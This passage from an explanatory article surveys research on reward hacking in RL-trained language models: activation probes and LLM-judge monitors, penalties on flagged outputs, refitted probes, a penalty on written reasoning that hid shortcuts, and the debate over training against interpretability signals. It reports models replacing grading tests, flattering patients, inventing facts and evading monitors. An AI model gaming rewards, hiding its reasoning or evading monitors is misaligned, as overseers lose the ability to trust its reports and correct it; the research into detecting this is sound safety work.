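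That forecast came from questioning the model. The researchers also found directions in its activations that corresponded to the three abilities, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Each ability was detectable in the activations a few steps before it appeared in the replies. But the researchers found these directions at step 200, after hacking was well established, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints, so a developer could not have used them as a warning during the same run. They might work in a later run with a similar model and reward, but the experiment did not test this.

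Removing the directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. This is evidence that the directions contribute to hacking. Removing them also caused more ordinary test failures, so the paper does not present this as a fix without drawbacks.

The warning score measures whether a model can recognize exploits, not whether it will use them. When the researchers replaced the flawed tests with complete ones, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the score stayed around 0.73. A developer who relied on the score alone would have thought the model was dangerous, and would have been partly right, since sustained hacking returned only 22 steps after the researchers restored the flawed tests.

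### Where these readings can be trusted

A probe can identify coding problems that a model is likely to fail, as long as they resemble the problems used to fit the probe. In a new programming language, the probe may do little better than the model's own output confidence, which needs no labeled examples. On a new benchmark, no probe reliably predicted whether a verdict was right, and some did no better than chance. A probe's success on new examples of the same task is therefore not enough reason to trust it on a different task.

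None of the code-correctness experiments tested a probe on outputs that an optimizer had selected or trained for. InfoRM's distance test and the coding experiment both examined policies during optimization and found useful signals. However, InfoRM's signal depended on a specially trained reward model, and the coding experiment's questions focused on known weaknesses in the tests.

A probe that recognizes hard problems could still help to set limits. For example, a developer could use a smaller n on prompts where the probe indicates that failure is likely. None of these experiments tested that use. Researchers would also need to show that the prompts a model tends to fail are the ones on which its proxy is easiest to exploit. That may not hold, because a model can fail at a task whose answers the proxy scores accurately.

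## Does a warning signal still work once a model is trained against it?

A developer who has a probe or a judge that recognizes bad outputs may want to use it in training, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever it flags an output. The detector then becomes a second proxy, and training favors outputs that it misjudges, because a hack that it misses avoids the penalty just as honest work does.

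A detector comes under less optimization pressure if the developer uses it only to decide when to stop a run and inspect it, because its alarms never change the model's weights. Some pressure remains if the developer keeps starting new runs until one passes. Suppose 95% of training runs end in reward hacking, and the detector catches nine in ten of them and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 runs, 145 would pass, and 95 of those would have ended in reward hacking. A developer who discards every flagged run and starts again therefore has about a two-in-three chance of ending up with a model that reward hacks.

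A detector can also filter finished outputs before users see them. Filtering doesn't change the model either, although a search over many outputs will favor those that get past the filter, as with the confidence thresholds described earlier. Training the model against the detector's alarms creates far more pressure to evade detection, since every update can make undetected hacks more likely.

### Penalizing what a monitor flags

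In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning in three environments, each with a known loophole. In a coding environment, the model could replace the tests that graded its solution. In a medical chat, it earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In an environment that rewarded detailed biographies, it could raise its score by inventing facts. The model found all three loopholes without hints, and the researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

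The study tested two kinds of monitor. One was a probe on the model's activations, fitted to examples from other tasks. The other was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged outputs using a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole.

In the coding environment, most runs ended in reward hacking even with a penalty for flagged outputs. The model learned to produce hacks that the monitor missed. After training with the judge, it was only slightly better at solving programming problems than before, and after training with the probe, it was slightly worse.

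A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate before training, both at preventing hacking and at improving the model's programming.

### Why random errors do less harm

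The rewards in the coding environment help explain this result. A solution that passes the tests earns 3.0, and code that compiles earns another 0.5. A flagged output loses 3.0. A successful hack earns the full 3.5, so with a monitor that catches 90% of hacks its expected reward is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

When hacking began to spread, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the expected reward for one is

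0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest work therefore has the higher expected reward, even though the monitor misses one hack in ten. The two options have equal expected reward at 82.5% accuracy. At 70%, the expected reward is 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest work, yet the artificial 70% monitor did at least as well as comparable real ones.

Real monitors do worse because their errors follow a pattern. Suppose a monitor also catches 90% of the hacks a model writes at first, but it always catches nine styles of hack and always misses a tenth, equally common style. Once the model finds that tenth style, each hack earns 3.5, nearly three times as much as honest work. If the monitor had the same accuracy but random errors, a hack in any style would earn 0.8 on average, so training would favor honest work instead.

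Like a reward model, a warning signal may be less accurate on the outputs that training produces than it was before training. In the biography environment, the probe caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

A developer can't use the artificial monitors in practice, because building one requires the correct label for every output. But the comparison suggests how to choose among real monitors. Four language-model judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once the model trained against them. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

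Keeping a second judge in reserve offered only limited protection. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 235B judge fell by 43% while the model trained against it. Wong and colleagues then gave the resulting outputs to three judges that came from other developers and had not been used in training. Their accuracy was also 30% to 34% lower, so the judges evidently shared some weaknesses. Stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

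### How hard the monitor should push

A light penalty did little to stop the hacking. Heavier or more frequent penalties suppressed it better, but they also increased the pressure on the model to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured part of this effect by comparing the probe's scores on the trained and original models' activations. The larger the penalty was relative to the rest of the reward, the more the trained model's activations tended to shift toward lower probe scores, although the correlation was weak (0.24 in magnitude). When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and set at its heaviest, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model produced almost nothing but wrong answers.

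The researchers also tried screening, which removes flagged outputs from the training data instead of penalizing them. Screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in activations, but some runs still ended in hacking because the model could use hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judges brought no benefit.

Fitting the probe to the loophole also helped. Wong and colleagues collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, fitted a new probe to them, and repeated the same runs with a penalty. None of the three ended in hacking, and the activations didn't shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted and lowered its score by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least as much as with the general-purpose probe (0.24). A developer who looked only at the low rate of hacking would not have noticed that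 the probe had become less trustworthy.

Easier problems made hacking less common even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs on the hardest problem set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set. This fits the calculation above, since honest attempts earn more when the model can solve more of the problems.

Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes in the other two environments. In the medical chat, improved monitors of both kinds reduced hacking by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. So including a monitor in the training objective can work, at least for a single 4-billion-parameter model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. Production systems probably have more varied hacks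 that nobody has labeled.

### Refitting the probe as the model changes

The probes in those experiments stayed fixed while the model changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes that the researchers refitted after every update to the model. It also uses the probes more directly. Each token's activations h receive a score z(h), which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

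max(0, 1 + z(h))

averaged over the tokens. This quantity reaches zero only when every score is −1 or lower. A KL penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make two models less willing to help with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused them, and the other was Mistral 7B, whose developers had not trained it to refuse. With fixed probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activations crossed the probe's boundary while the behavior stayed largely the same. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and the models kept most of their general ability.

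Refitting the probe probably works because it removes an easy way to lower the score. Suppose training shifts the activations for harmful and harmless texts by the same amount, so that a fixed probe gives every text a lower score. A refitted probe learns the difference between the two groups again, so its boundary moves with them and the shift no longer lowers the score. The model can still lower its score by producing outputs that resemble the harmless texts.

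Refitting also takes no new human labels, unlike refreshing a reward model. Each time, the researchers recorded the current model's activations on the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts. But every refitted probe might miss a new kind of harmful output that is unlike any of those texts.

A similar experiment on honesty tested whether Qwen3-14B contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. Training against refitted probes raised its honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability.

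The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models. These had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as on the original models. So new probes could still detect both properties after this amount of training. But they were classifying labeled examples like those used in training, which is easier than finding the failures that remain in a trained model's own outputs.

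The change in behavior was also not always what a developer would want. At most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were garbled, especially from Mistral. Responses in the honesty experiment, however, stayed coherent and relevant.

The researchers chose which version of each model to analyze by measuring its behavior and general ability directly. A developer who had only the probe's score would not have known when to stop training. The experiment's objective also did not reward harmful answers, whereas in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a hack that escaped the monitor earned the full reward. Refitted probes have not yet been shown to work when models have such a strong incentive to misbehave.

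### When the training method decides the outcome

An earlier experiment suggests that a probe can also keep working through training without being refitted, depending on how the developer uses it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B to respond less offensively to toxic online comments. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. Either a probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

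They also fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments, which normally makes it more toxic, and added the probe's score to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows how often the final models produced toxic responses and how well probes could still detect toxicity. They fitted the held-back probes before training and the new ones afterwards.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, held-back probes | AUROC, new probes |
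|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. DPO reduced this share whether a probe or the text classifier made the choices, while the penalty only slightly limited the increase from fine-tuning. Surprisingly, toxicity became hardest to detect when the model trained on the classifier's choices, with no probe involved (first row).

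Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe encourages the model to keep the internal features that separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones. The timing of the scores may matter too. The probe rated all the responses before training began, so the model could not find new responses that the probe would misjudge. In the fine-tuning experiment, by contrast, training adjusted the activations directly to lower the probe's score. Afterwards, the probe used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a penalty.

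An alarm can fail even when its AUROC is high. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered the scores of toxic and harmless responses together. If so, the alarm would miss many toxic responses until the developer reset its threshold. These results are tentative because the researchers used one small model and one seed, and they describe the measurements as noisy.

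### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that reasoning for signs of hacking. Google avoids penalizing its models for what they write there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) supports this policy with the example of a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

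Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

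If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 but only 80 of the 126, so the number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a slight improvement, even though the model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely cause of their absence in the other run. Both runs were small, though, and the affected one was not part of any production model. Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalizing a model's reasoning for signs of hacking can obscure the reasoning without stopping the hacking.

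### Never train on the signal, or train and keep checking

The case against training on such signals is older than these experiments. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" and Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 description of the practice as "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or the tools used to analyze that process.

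The main argument for the rule is that developers need a test that training has not influenced. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and, if that becomes unreliable, its activations. Once the developer trains on the activations as well, a clean probe result could mean either that the model behaves well or that the probe can no longer detect bad behavior.

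Supporters of training on internal signals expect it to give developers finer control. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes the company's plan to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, defends research on the question without claiming that the method is ready for use. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some proxy, and that only experiments can show whether internal signals break more easily than judgments of behavior. Training also tends to take the easiest route, so a detector can work even if it can be fooled, as long as fooling it is harder than behaving well. In the calculation from the coding environment, the monitor met this condition when honest work earned 1.25 and hacking earned 0.8.

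Nanda also questions whether interpretability tools are good enough yet to serve as an independent test. Keeping these tools out of training doesn't guarantee that they will stay reliable. In the toxicity experiment, probes lost the most accuracy after the model was trained on a text classifier's choices. Jacob Drori and colleagues reported in 2026 that training on outputs alone can also make a model's written reasoning less informative.

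Unlike supporters of training against probes, opponents expect stronger optimization to make a model harder and harder to read, until even new probes fail. Nanda shares this worry about repeatedly refitting the probe, because that trains the model to be difficult to probe at all. He thinks a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably still fit a new one afterward. The experiment with refitted probes supports his view of fixed probes, since new probes could detect harmfulness even in the models that had evaded the fixed ones. It doesn't yet support his worry about refitting, because new probes also worked after refitting, but the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimization.

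Those who favor refitting probes can reply that a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to treat them differently, so the distinction should remain somewhere in its activations and new probes should keep finding it however long training lasts. This argument is stronger for whether a model recognizes a harmful request than for why it acts as it does. A model may need to recognize a dangerous question to answer it safely, but it doesn't need to keep an easily readable sign that it is exploiting a flaw in its tests.

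An experiment could distinguish between the two predictions by rewarding the unwanted behavior, training against refitted probes for several lengths of time, and having people judge the outputs at each stage. It would also need detectors that are not used in training and are of a different kind from those that are, since judges from other developers shared some of the Qwen judge's weaknesses. Developers who adopt the method would need such detectors too, but could use them only sparingly. Each time they reject a model because a held-back detector flagged it and then train another, they select for models that the detector misses.
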